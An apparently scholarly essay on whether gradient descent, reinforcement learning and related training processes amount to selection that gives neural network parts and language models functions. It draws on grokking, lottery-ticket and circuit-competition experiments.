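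To train the same model by random mutation, a program adds a small random number to each weight, measures the loss, and keeps the new weights only if the loss has not risen. If the first random changes are +0.05 and −0.12, the loss rises to about 0.57, so the program goes back to 0 and 0. If the next changes are +0.14 and +0.03, the loss falls to about 0.34, so the program keeps them and mutates again from there. This procedure makes variants, tests them and discards the failures. Gradient descent from zero always approaches 0.5 and 0.5, but random mutation may end elsewhere, because any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct output. One run might end near 0.7 and 0.3, and another near 0.4 and 0.6.

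The program keeps only one model at a time, but Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection doesn't need a population. The paper's example is a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. If we spun all the wheels once a second, it would take about 10²⁵ years to hit on a given phrase. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, it would take about ten minutes, with one lock and no reproduction. Arthur calls this cumulative selection, and points out that we can select a dish from a menu without having several menus. The argument seems fair for random mutation, where every step has a winner and a loser, but it doesn't show that gradient descent is selection, because gradient descent has no losers.

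### Trying answers and rewarding them

In reinforcement learning the model does try alternatives. A common family of methods, called policy gradient, makes an answer more probable according to the reward it earned. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and can answer only "Canberra" or "Sydney", each with probability 0.5. The probabilities come from two scores called logits, both 0 at the start. The model happens to draw "Canberra", and a grader gives it a reward of 1. The program multiplies the reward by a step size, here 0.1. It raises the drawn answer's logit by this product times one minus that answer's probability, and lowers the other logit by the product times the other answer's probability. The logits move by +0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.525. If the model had drawn "Sydney" and earned nothing, neither logit would have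 moved.

This is much more like the rat that learns to pull a lever. "Canberra" becomes more likely because the model gave that answer and it earned a reward. Even if the grader rewarded both answers equally, whichever one the model gave first would become more likely, just as a gene can spread by chance alone. These chance gains cancel out on average.

The average update resembles the replicator equation, a standard equation of evolutionary theory that describes competing types in a population. Averaged over possible draws, the logit of answer *i* changes by the step size times pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the answer's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. In the replicator equation, a type's share changes at the rate qᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), where qᵢ is the share, wᵢ the type's fitness and w̄ the average fitness, so a type spreads if its fitness is above average.

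The two expressions have the same form, but the replicator equation describes changes in shares, whereas policy gradient changes logits. If only "Canberra" earns a reward and its probability is 0.5, ordinary policy gradient raises that probability half as fast as the replicator equation would with the same step size. If its probability is 0.01, policy gradient raises it only about a fiftieth as fast. A good answer that the model rarely gives therefore spreads much more slowly than an equally good and equally rare gene.

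A variant called the natural gradient removes the discrepancy. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the logits. Each logit then moves in proportion to rᵢ − r̄, and for small steps the average change in the probabilities follows the replicator equation exactly. This assumes that each question has its own logits. In a language model, the same weights produce the logits for every question, so rewarding one answer also changes the logits for other questions, and the match is only approximate.

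Pre-training can change a model's probabilities in exactly the same way, so the change alone does not show that the model has undergone selection. Suppose the model again gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, and the next word in the training text is "Canberra". One step of gradient descent on the prediction loss, again with step size 0.1, moves the logits by +0.05 and −0.05. The model has drawn no answer and received no reward, since the word came from whoever wrote the text.

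### Choosing among whole models

Developers also choose among models. They may save copies of the weights at intervals during training, called checkpoints, or start several training runs with different settings and different random starting weights. They then test the results and keep the best. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes a case in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues wanted a network that could sort pictures into eight categories, such as animals, boats and faces. They trained networks on a similar task, changing the weights slightly after each picture to reduce the error, but they chose the architecture, or layout of layers and connections, by building and testing several and keeping the one that performed best.

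The choice also distinguishes what the network was selected for from its accidental benefits. Activity in the chosen network's highest layer predicted nearly half of the variation in neural activity in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. This result greatly interested the researchers, but they had trained the network without any brain data and chosen its architecture for sorting pictures. Resembling a monkey's brain was therefore a side effect, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. Elber-Dorozko compares such side effects to the heat from a light bulb, whose mechanism is designed to give light.

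Choosing among whole models is selection in the ordinary sense, but it explains much less about a model than its training does. Picking one of a thousand finished models provides at most about ten bits of information, equivalent to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The choice can explain why a company uses one model and not another, but not how billions of weights came to work together. Evolution also gains little information per generation, but each generation descends from the survivors of the last, so the gains accumulate. Developers' choices would accumulate in this way only if they restarted training from the winner and chose again many times.

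### What the equations show

The most general equation for selection is due to George Price. If θ is some trait and *w* is relative fitness, meaning an item's number of successors divided by the average number, then the change in the average trait is

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

The covariance term is the change that occurs because items with some values of the trait leave more successors than others. The remaining term, often called the transmission term, is the change that occurs because successors differ from the items they came from. Suppose a programmer has two networks, one whose first weight is 0 and one whose first weight is 0.2, and replaces them with one exact copy of the first and three of the second. The average first weight rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and all of this rise falls in the covariance term.

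When there is only one network, its relative fitness must be 1, so nothing can covary with it and the covariance term is zero. In the two-weight example, the first weight rises from 0 to 0.1, and this whole change falls in the transmission term. We should expect this if selection happens in populations. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the dominant twentieth-century theory of evolution as a theory about the statistics of populations, not individual organisms.

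But the result depends on what we count. We could treat "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the types and their probabilities as shares in a population. When the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.5 to 0.525, the whole change is then in the covariance term, whether it came from a reward or from the next word in a text. Price's equation holds for any items we count, so we can't use it to decide which description is right. Frank (2012) calls it "simply a mathematical equivalence relation". *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank 2026) traces many splits of this kind to the rule that divides the change in a product into two terms. An average is a sum of products of shares and values, so we can always divide its change into a part due to the shares and a part due to the values.

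Russell Lande's equation is closer to gradient descent. It gives the change in a population's average traits as

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄,

where ∇ln W̄ is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness and G is a table of the population's heritable variances and covariances. In this form it assumes that the traits have a roughly normal distribution and that the fitness of a given set of traits does not depend on how common it is. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the equation "literally gradient ascent". However, G measures how much the members of the population differ. If all the deer in a herd inherited the same leg length, then G would be zero for leg length, and the herd's legs would not grow longer however useful that might be. The two-weight model has no variation at all, and yet both of its weights change.

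*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes natural selection and gradient descent with one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M rescales the step, the bias b includes terms such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For natural selection, M is the population's covariance matrix, while for plain gradient descent it is the step size. Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the variants converge on their average. The population's covariances then shrink towards zero, and he replaces them with other measures of curvature.

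This replacement is mathematically valid, but it removes the feature that matters for functions. A variance measures how much real items differ, whereas an engineer picks the step size. Selection stops when the variance is zero, but gradient descent can continue without any variance. Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". His *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025) uses machine learning as a source of hypotheses about how biological circuits work, which can be useful even if the two processes confer different functions or only one of them confers any.

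*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) offers a more direct comparison. It considers a single network that changes by random mutation. At each step, every weight gets an independent random change with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The program accepts the changes if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it accepts them with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes the test stricter. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, when the mutations are small enough, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. Averaging over many runs from the same starting point cancels the noise and leaves only the descent. In simulations, they found a similar match for mutations of finite size in both shallow and deep networks.

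The averaging is essential. In the two-weight example, if σ is 0.01 and β is 10, the equivalent step size is 0.0005, so it takes about two hundred mutations to match one ordinary step. Over that many mutations, the noise would typically move each weight by about 0.14, more than the 0.1 it gains from the descent, so a single run would look very little like gradient descent at that stage. If the program instead accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the weights still move downhill on average, but the average step size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

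The proof shows that a simple kind of selection amounts, on average, to gradient descent. It doesn't follow that gradient descent is a kind of selection. Just as you can write down 7, the average total of two dice, without throwing them, a process can produce the average result of selection without selecting anything.

Grimmer objects instead that the rule for accepting mutations comes from statistical physics and has nothing to do with population genetics. He starts from a large asexual population and shows that one can divide it into lineages whose averages move by gradient steps, with the variance within a lineage taking the place of the step size. Many standard training methods become faithful simulations of evolution if one adds the right amount of random noise, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the variance is changing. Adam, a widely used method, also needs a change to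 its momentum term. This is a stronger connection than Whitelam and colleagues', but it does not show that ordinary training is selection, because ordinary training doesn't add this noise. Even with the noise, the population would exist only in the interpretation, since the computer stores a single set of weights.

### Why the same mathematics can describe things without functions

The equations also apply to things that plainly have no functions. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from 1990s work on physical particles, which drift downhill in a force field while random collisions knock them about. We would not say that a speck of dust settling in water has the function of being near the bottom. Frank shows that Bayes' rule for updating probabilities has the same form as the equation for selection, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness. When a test result makes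 a doctor more confident that a patient has measles and less confident that it is flu, the probabilities change as the shares of two competing types would, but the measles hypothesis does not acquire the function of predicting test results.

If shared mathematics were enough to confer functions, there would be functions nearly everywhere. The equations describe how quantities change, but on a selected-effect theory, function also depends on what the quantities belong to and why they changed. Two processes can have all the same numbers and still differ in both respects, as the "Canberra" examples do.

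### The analogy with evolution

Several writers have argued that training is a form of evolution, or very like it. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman notes that training is slow, needs enormous amounts of data and can destroy old skills while adding new ones, which is truer of evolution than of human learning. He compares human learning to what a trained model does when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. He adds that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness, so computing the gradient directly is just a more efficient way to get the same update. The comparison may be a good guide to what networks are like, which is Buckman's aim. But selected-effect functions depend on how the update came about, and computing the gradient is more efficient precisely because it doesn't produce and test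 the variants.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take the comparison more literally in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*. They treat the possible settings of a model's weights as the population and each training step as a small mutation. But the members of a population have to exist, and a merely possible setting does not. They also define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection across generations, but a gradient step is not blind, because the program calculates its direction. They acknowledge that talk of models "surviving" and "dying" is their own metaphor.

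In one sense, each gradient step selects the best of all the small steps the program could have taken. A hiker who reads a contour map and takes the steepest path down also selects a path in this sense, without trying the others. Natural selection differs from choice with foresight because it works by trying alternatives and discarding them. Gradient descent is more like the hiker with the map than like a hundred hikers who set off at random, of whom only the lowest continues.

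In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) suggests comparing training with what happens in a brain during a lifetime, rather than with evolution, as is usual. The reason given is that evolution produced the brain's architecture and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself the learning rule, and adjusts connections within an architecture that people have chosen. Another forum member proposed a comparison with *E. coli*, which follows a gradient towards food by swimming and tumbling, without any bacterium having to die. This comparison helps separate following a gradient from selection, although evolution presumably gave the bacterium its way of swimming.

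Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (If Anyone Builds It) stresses a different contrast. They write that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters to produce some outward behaviour, but natural selection has to work through a genome of about 750 megabytes, which then builds a whole brain, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They conclude that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, and that we should not expect gradient descent to produce the friendship and honesty that evolution produced in some humans.

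The size of the genome makes no difference to whether a process confers functions. The directness of gradient descent could even be a reason to think that it does confer them. A harmless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one, but each step of gradient descent changes a weight according to that weight's own estimated effect on the loss. The effects of weights might therefore explain their values better than the effects of genes explain their frequencies.

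Arthur goes further and counts stochastic gradient descent, the usual kind, as cumulative selection. Each step of this method uses a random sample of the training data. For Arthur, cumulative selection requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that the system's present state resembles its recent ones. Weights vary as the sample changes, and they change less when the loss is near its minimum, so good states last longer. Arthur considers the objection that the gradient biases this variation, and replies that counting biased searches as selection does little harm. He compares them to selective breeding, which we call selection even though the breeder is in control.

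The comparison with breeding is not convincing, because a breeder who wants woolly sheep keeps some sheep from breeding, while gradient descent excludes nothing. Arthur's three conditions are also very broad. A ball rolling about in a shaken bowl seems to meet them, since its position varies randomly, it stays longer near the bottom and it never jumps far. This may not matter for Arthur's aim of explaining how complexity can arise without populations. But the ball's position has no function, so his account offers no reason to think that gradient descent gives weights functions.

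### Which processes confer functions

Millikan's direct proper functions require both copying and a useful effect of the earlier copies. Gradient descent roughly meets the copying requirement, so copying is not the main obstacle. In the two-weight example, w₁ is 0.1 after the first step and 0.18 after the second. If it had been 0.2 after the first step, it would have been 0.27 after the second. Each value depends on and resembles the previous one, which is roughly what Millikan means by reproduction.

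The trouble is that earlier weights need not have done anything useful. At the start both weights were 0 and contributed nothing to the output, so no good effect of theirs can explain why the program raised them. It raised them because of what larger weights *would* do. A defender could point to the end of training, when the weights stay at 0.5 because they now give the right output. But persisting because of an effect is not enough, as Boorse's leaking hose showed, and there were no rivals that lost out. The weights 0.1 and 0.1 did not compete with 0.18 and 0.18 but turned into them. Gradient descent on a prediction loss therefore probably does not confer direct proper functions on weights. (Whether parts of one network compete with one another, as Garson's theory requires, is a separate question.)

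Random mutation fits Millikan's account of direct proper functions better than gradient descent does. The surviving weights are copies of earlier ones, with small changes, and they survive because those earlier weights gave a lower loss than the alternatives the program tried. They can therefore have the direct proper function of producing accurate outputs. So two networks with identical weights could differ in their direct functions merely because one learned by mutation and the other by gradient descent. Some people will find this absurd, but Millikan can reply that the networks may still share a *derived* proper function.

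The gradient-descent program probably has a function of its own, because engineers wrote it to produce networks with a low loss and other engineers copied it because it did this well. Its function is to fit weights to training data, as the function of a chameleon's pigment mechanism is to match the skin to its surroundings. A network that the program produces then has the derived function of doing whatever gives a low loss on that data. On Millikan's theory, the network therefore gets a function connected to the training objective whether or not gradient descent is a form of selection.

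This also answers an argument for extending selected-effect theory to gradient descent itself. The argument is that a weight's effect on the loss explains its value, while its other effects, such as heating the computer chip, do not, and that this explanation remains true if the weight is later corrupted. Gradient descent would then meet all three of the usual demands on a theory of function without discarding any variants. But a slope also explains where a ball comes to rest, and the ball still has that history if someone later moves it. The obvious difference is that somebody set up the network's training to achieve a low loss. If that is why the weight has a function and the ball does not, the function derives from the training program and its makers, and we need not say that descending a slope confers functions by itself.

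Policy gradient more plausibly confers direct functions, at least on answers. If each pull of the lever is a copy of the rat's earlier pulls, as Millikan thinks, then each "Canberra" is plausibly a copy of earlier ones that earned rewards, while "Sydney" became less likely. Answering "Canberra" would then have the direct proper function of earning the reward. Kingsbury's doubt about the rat applies here too, since we could say instead that the model has one lasting disposition that became stronger. Even if the answers have direct functions, the weights that produce them may not, because the program changed the weights by gradient steps and never tried out alternatives.

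Shea's theory is less restrictive. Policy gradient clearly counts as what he calls learning with feedback, because earning a reward for an answer makes the model more likely to give it again. The toy models would still have no task functions, because a model that has only ever faced one question can't produce an outcome robustly. A language model can do so if it learns to answer many questions correctly, in many different wordings.

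Prediction is a harder case for Shea. The two-weight model never produced the right output before it had learned to, and it learned from outputs of 0, 0.2 and 0.36. Shea allows near misses to stabilise an outcome, so these outputs may be good enough. But in pre-training the text supplies the right word whether or not the model was close. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 gets a larger push towards it than one that gave it 0.5. One could say that such a model learns from being told the answer and not from the results of its own attempts. But the size of each correction depends on the model's own prediction, which is a kind of feedback, so pre-training probably satisfies Shea's definition, though less clearly than reinforcement learning does. If it does not, a predictor can still have a task function by design.

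Choosing among whole models can add further functions. On Millikan's theory, a company's copies of the winning model can have a direct proper function, as can copies of any model copied for what it did. Shea would count this as selection only if copying by companies is cultural selection, and otherwise as design. The function depends on the test used to choose the model. Suppose training lowered a prediction loss, but the company chose the checkpoint that answered the most exam questions correctly, even though a later checkpoint predicted text better. The copies then have a direct function of answering exam questions correctly and a derived function of predicting text, and a confident guess could serve one function but not the other.

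## Experiments on competition between parts of a network

A step of gradient descent changes a network's weights without discarding a rival model, but parts within that network might still compete. If some parts persist at the expense of others because of what they do, those parts have functions on Garson's theory.

The competing parts are usually circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying an earlier word. Researchers often study a circuit by removing it from the finished network and seeing what the network can no longer do. This reveals the circuit's causal role, but not why training kept it. To learn why, they have to follow the circuit through the checkpoints saved during training or, better, change something partway through and let training continue.

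### Keeping and discarding weights

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for small trainable networks inside large ones. They trained a network with 266,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, deleted the smallest weights, about a fifth of the total, and reset the rest to their initial random values. They then repeated the procedure on the smaller network. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network had. Its performance fell back to the full network's only when 3.6% were left.

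Frankle and Carbin called these small networks "winning tickets" because their random starting values were lucky. When they gave the 21% network new random values, it took about two and a half times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

In this procedure, the experimenters discard most of the weights, choosing which ones by size alone, so it doesn't show that ordinary training selects anything. Frankle and Carbin did conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a subset of well-initialised weights, which would be much closer to selection within a network, but they described this as untested. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report much support for the original hypothesis but note that researchers lack an agreed experimental setting.

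Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed ordinary training altogether. They gave a network random weights and never changed them. Instead, each weight had a score, and the network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch of examples, the program changed the scores by the rule

s ← s − α (∂L/∂I) Z w,

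where *w* is the fixed weight, *Z* is the output of the unit it comes from, *I* is the total input to the unit it leads to, *L* is the loss and α is the step size. A weight's score therefore rises when the signal *Zw* pushes the receiving unit in the direction that lowers the loss. When one weight's score overtakes another's, the first takes the second's place. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch, provided that the loss is smooth enough.

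From a network of 69 million random weights, the program picked out 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of a large set of photographs correctly. A conventionally trained network of 21.8 million weights did equally well, while training all 69 million would have given 78.1%. Accuracy depended on how the random weights were chosen, and was highest when the weights in each layer had the same size and differed only in sign. On an easier set of pictures, widening the network improved accuracy even when the number of weights in use stayed the same, as one would expect if having more candidates helped the program find better ones.

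The method also works on language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built translation models by reusing a single layer of random weights, selecting different weights from it each time. With help from a trained component that turned words into numbers, these models reached 98% and 92% of the scores of two trained models.

Ramanujan and colleagues' network meets Garson's requirement about as clearly as a kitten's brain does. Each layer has a fixed number of places, so one weight can enter only if another leaves, and a weight keeps its place because the signals it passes on lower the loss. However, the program also updates the scores of unused weights, based on what they would contribute, so a weight first enters because of a calculated contribution rather than an actual one, and it acquires a function only if it stays. Developers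 don't ordinarily train language models by choosing among fixed weights, so we also need to know whether anything similar happens when the weights themselves change.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a 113-hour clock and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it rather suddenly began to answer nearly all the new ones correctly too. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

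Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once, each with a different frequency, which is the number of times the position goes round the circle as the number increases from 0 to 113. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, each circle contributes a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where *k* is the frequency. Every circle gives its highest score to the right answer, but the wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from circle to circle, so the right answer stands out when the network adds the scores.

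Removing any of the five frequencies from the trained network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The five frequencies therefore have a causal role in adding, and the rest of the output mostly raises the loss.

To find out how this circuit arose, Nanda and colleagues went back to the checkpoints and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

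- **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400. The network learned the training sums without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. The network did steadily worse on the training sums when deprived of the five frequencies, so it was coming to depend on them, although its accuracy on new sums had hardly changed.
- **Clean-up**, up to about pass 14,000. The remains of the memorised solution faded, and performance on new sums suddenly improved.

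*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these measurements as tracking two competing strategies, but the measurements alone don't establish competition, since one circuit could grow while another shrank for unrelated reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This works well for tracing how the successful mechanism developed, but it may miss unsuccessful ones that nobody thought to look for.

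Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offered an explanation that does involve competition. It relies on weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. The program minimises

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it can produce confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every sum it has to store, whereas a circuit that adds needs no more for a thousand sums than for a hundred. With enough training sums, then, the adding circuit is the more efficient one. It takes longer to form, but once it has formed, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other.

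One circuit's growth should harm the other because both contribute to the same output. As the adding circuit grows, less error remains to be corrected, so the gradient that kept the memorising weights large gets weaker, while weight decay keeps shrinking them.

Varma and colleagues tested the claim about efficiency by training some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the number of sums increased, these networks needed larger weights to answer with the same confidence, while networks that had learned to add did not.

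In a more striking test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add perfectly and kept training them on a small subset of the same sums. If efficiency explains why the adding circuit survives, it should lose out when there are so few sums that memorising them is more efficient. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, which they called "ungrokking". The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as it probably would have if the adding circuit had simply worn away on its own. When the two circuits were about equally efficient, a network could end up with a mixture of both and middling accuracy, although few runs clearly did (at least 6 of 200).

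Ungrokking is much better evidence about why a circuit persists than removing the circuit would be. The networks could already add, and they lost the ability because it no longer gave an advantage on the sums left in the training set. This is like cleaning the soot off Manchester and watching the dark moths disappear. The explanation is incomplete, though, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits.

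### Rival frequencies

The frequencies in modular addition also form something closer to a population. Nanda and colleagues' network used five, but networks that start from different random weights settle on different ones. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines what determines which frequencies survive. Addition on a 59-hour clock has 29 possible frequencies, all present to some degree in the random starting weights. After training, only three to five typically remained.

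The frequencies that started out strongest were the most likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate. To check that strength was the cause, Ding and colleagues changed the strength of one frequency before training began. It survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. Networks with more room to represent each number kept more frequencies. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise.

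Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. But the surviving frequencies also depend on one another. When the researchers kept only one, the network could not add. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Garson can accept this, since he allows the members of a population to cooperate.

A harder question is whether the surviving frequencies persisted because of what they did. On a clock with a prime number of hours, no frequency is inherently better for adding than another. The network may therefore have kept frequency 14 rather than 15 just because 14 started out stronger, which seems more like luck than selection. But weight decay shrinks whatever doesn't help to lower the loss, so the network still has frequency 14 at all because 14 helps it add. Similarly, the first of several identical seeds to germinate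 may shade out the rest by luck, but it has leaves because leaves catch light.

The analogy gives Garson only limited support, because the seedling's leaves get their function from a long history of earlier leaves, not from the seedling's victory over its neighbours. On his theory, a frequency's function would have to come from its own contest, which strength apparently decided. Ding and colleagues changed a frequency's strength but not its usefulness, so their experiment doesn't settle the matter.

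### The rise and fall of in-context learning

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, can disappear with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a task they could solve either by using the examples in front of them or by remembering answers from training. The networks first used the examples and later came to rely on memory, while the training loss kept falling.

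Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a network which at first relied on its prompt ended up with a hybrid strategy that used both memory and the prompt. They trained the network, which had two layers, to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to be labelled, which was always of the same kind as one of the first two. To see which strategy the network was using, they swapped the labels in the prompt. A network that relied on the prompt would give the swapped label, and one that relied on memory would give the old one. The network gave the swapped label at first. By the end it remembered the old label, but could give it only if that label also appeared somewhere in the prompt.

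Both strategies used the same second layer, which found a label in the prompt and copied it to the output, but the first layer changed. Early on, it attached information about each character to the label that followed, so the second layer could find the label of the matching character. Later, it mostly processed each label by itself, and the second layer found the label it had learned to associate with the character.

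Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping layers between checkpoints of one training run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. When they kept the first layer as it was at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour hardly changed from then on.

The experiments also showed that the memory strategy, which won the competition, had helped in-context learning develop. A new network struggled to learn a task that only in-context learning could solve. It learned quickly if it was given the second layer from a network whose training had ended with the memory strategy. But if a network had already fully learned the memory strategy, in-context learning did not appear even when the data allowed it.

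Singh and colleagues summarise these relations in a small model, whose loss has the form

(E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖².

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of in-context learning and the memory strategy. The two strategies share some parts, *a* and *d* stand for the parts unique to each, and the last term penalises the network for having both. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, and the network ends up using the one that forms faster. If μ is positive, only the memory strategy can do so, and it eventually replaces in-context learning. According to this model, in-context learning should last if it is as accurate as the memory strategy. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching character in the prompt identical to the one to be labelled, and in-context learning persisted, including in larger networks.

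The intervention gives good evidence that the success of in-context learning affects whether it lasts. But the same first-layer parts came to do something different, much as one set of weights turns into the next. They did not die out and leave room for others, whereas the losing synapse in Garson's case is gone. The second layer's parts persisted and were useful throughout, but neither strategy's success required eliminating a rival second layer.

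Experiments that fix some weights and train the rest also call for caution. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of similar circuits, found that the result can depend on which network the fixed weights come from. This is less of a worry when researchers swap layers within a single run.

### By-products and leftovers

Nanda and colleagues tested their network on sums that were not in its training data, so success on those sums cannot have helped the adding circuit survive. The circuit survived because it answered the training sums with smaller weights. Its success on new sums may therefore be only a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy.

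The adding circuit's ability to answer new sums is probably not a by-product. The circuit is efficient because it uses one procedure for all the sums, and that same procedure answers the new ones. Similarly, a heart's pumping today is not a by-product, even though selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping on other days. If the adding circuit has a selected-effect function, adding is a natural description of it, and a wrong answer to a new sum would be a failure. The memorising circuit's function would at most be to give the stored answers, so its wrong answer to a new sum would not be a failure.

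Networks also contain parts that seem to do nothing useful. The component of Nanda and colleagues' network that turns numbers into positions on circles had six strong frequencies, but later parts made significant use of only five. The sixth may never have helped, or it may have once helped and then stopped, like the emu's wings. We can't tell which by examining the finished network, but we might be able to by removing the sixth frequency from earlier checkpoints. If removing it raises the loss at any of them, it was once useful. Cummins's account of function doesn't depend on the answer, because it ignores a part's past.

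### Is there a population?

Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another's survival, and the parts of a network easily meet this requirement. All the circuits contribute to the same output, and training adjusts each of them in response to the same error, so nearly every part affects how nearly every other part develops. By Garson's measure of linkage, a whole network might count as a single population. If so, the requirement does little to separate parts with functions from parts without them, and the distinction depends mostly on his other condition, that some parts outlast others because of what they do.

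Ramanujan and colleagues' fixed weights satisfy both conditions. Memorising and adding circuits probably do too, at least with weight decay, since one fades as the other takes over its role, and changing the data can reverse the result. The frequencies are a population, but which ones survive may depend more on an early advantage than on usefulness. In-context learning fits the theory badly because the parts that changed strategy were not replaced. Where training strengthens a useful part without weakening any other, Garson would say that it can amplify a function but not create one, as he says of Hebbian learning.

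Developers could also build competition into a network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training loss that makes groups of units compete for use and for capacity. The groups came to specialise in different kinds of data, and the network was as accurate as an ordinary one. However, the method covered only a few layers and did not recover complete circuits, and it doesn't show how much competition occurs in networks not designed for it.

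Extending the results on addition to language models would be risky. Varma and colleagues point out that grokking needs two clearly separate kinds of circuit, one that forms quickly but is inefficient and one that forms slowly but is efficient. They expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuit, which form at different speeds and contribute to different aspects of the task. A circuit that handles spelling, for example, may never compete with one that handles arithmetic.

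Researchers could test directly for competition between two circuits by returning to a checkpoint where both are still present, removing the one that later prevailed, and repeating the rest of training on the same data. If the remaining circuit now survives, the two were competing. If it still fades, it would have faded whether or not the other was present.

A further experiment would show whether frequencies survive training because they are useful or merely because they start out strong. On a clock with 12 hours, unlike one with 59, some frequencies are less informative than others. Frequency 6, for example, can only distinguish odd numbers from even ones. One could start such a frequency at the same strength as a more informative one, train many networks, and count how often each survives. If the more informative frequencies usually survived and the others didn't, they would have survived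 because of what they did, and Garson would have good reason to say that they are *for* adding.

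## What language models were trained to do

Training scored the clock-adding networks only on their sums, so a circuit that survived in one of them is probably for adding, if it is for anything. It is harder to say what training favoured in a chatbot. Pre-training scores a model on its prediction of the next token, and later stages score whole answers. When ChatGPT says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, it might be performing the function of predicting a word, pleasing a rater or stating a fact.

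### Whether models only predict

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) dispute the popular view that a language model "just" predicts the next token. They quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls this an engineering fact. It is correct as an account of how a model produces text. In the same sense, a pianist only presses keys and pedals, but she is also playing Chopin. Grzankowski et al. dispute the further claim that predicting the next token is the only thing a language model is *for*. If that were so, it would be hard to fault a model for biased answers, though we do fault an adviser for bad advice.

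A language model crunches numbers, but Grzankowski and colleagues think we may also call it a predictor, because training adjusted its weights according to how well it predicted tokens. Developers then adjust the weights further according to how well the model answers questions or gives advice. If the earlier adjustments made it a predictor, the later ones should make it more than a predictor.

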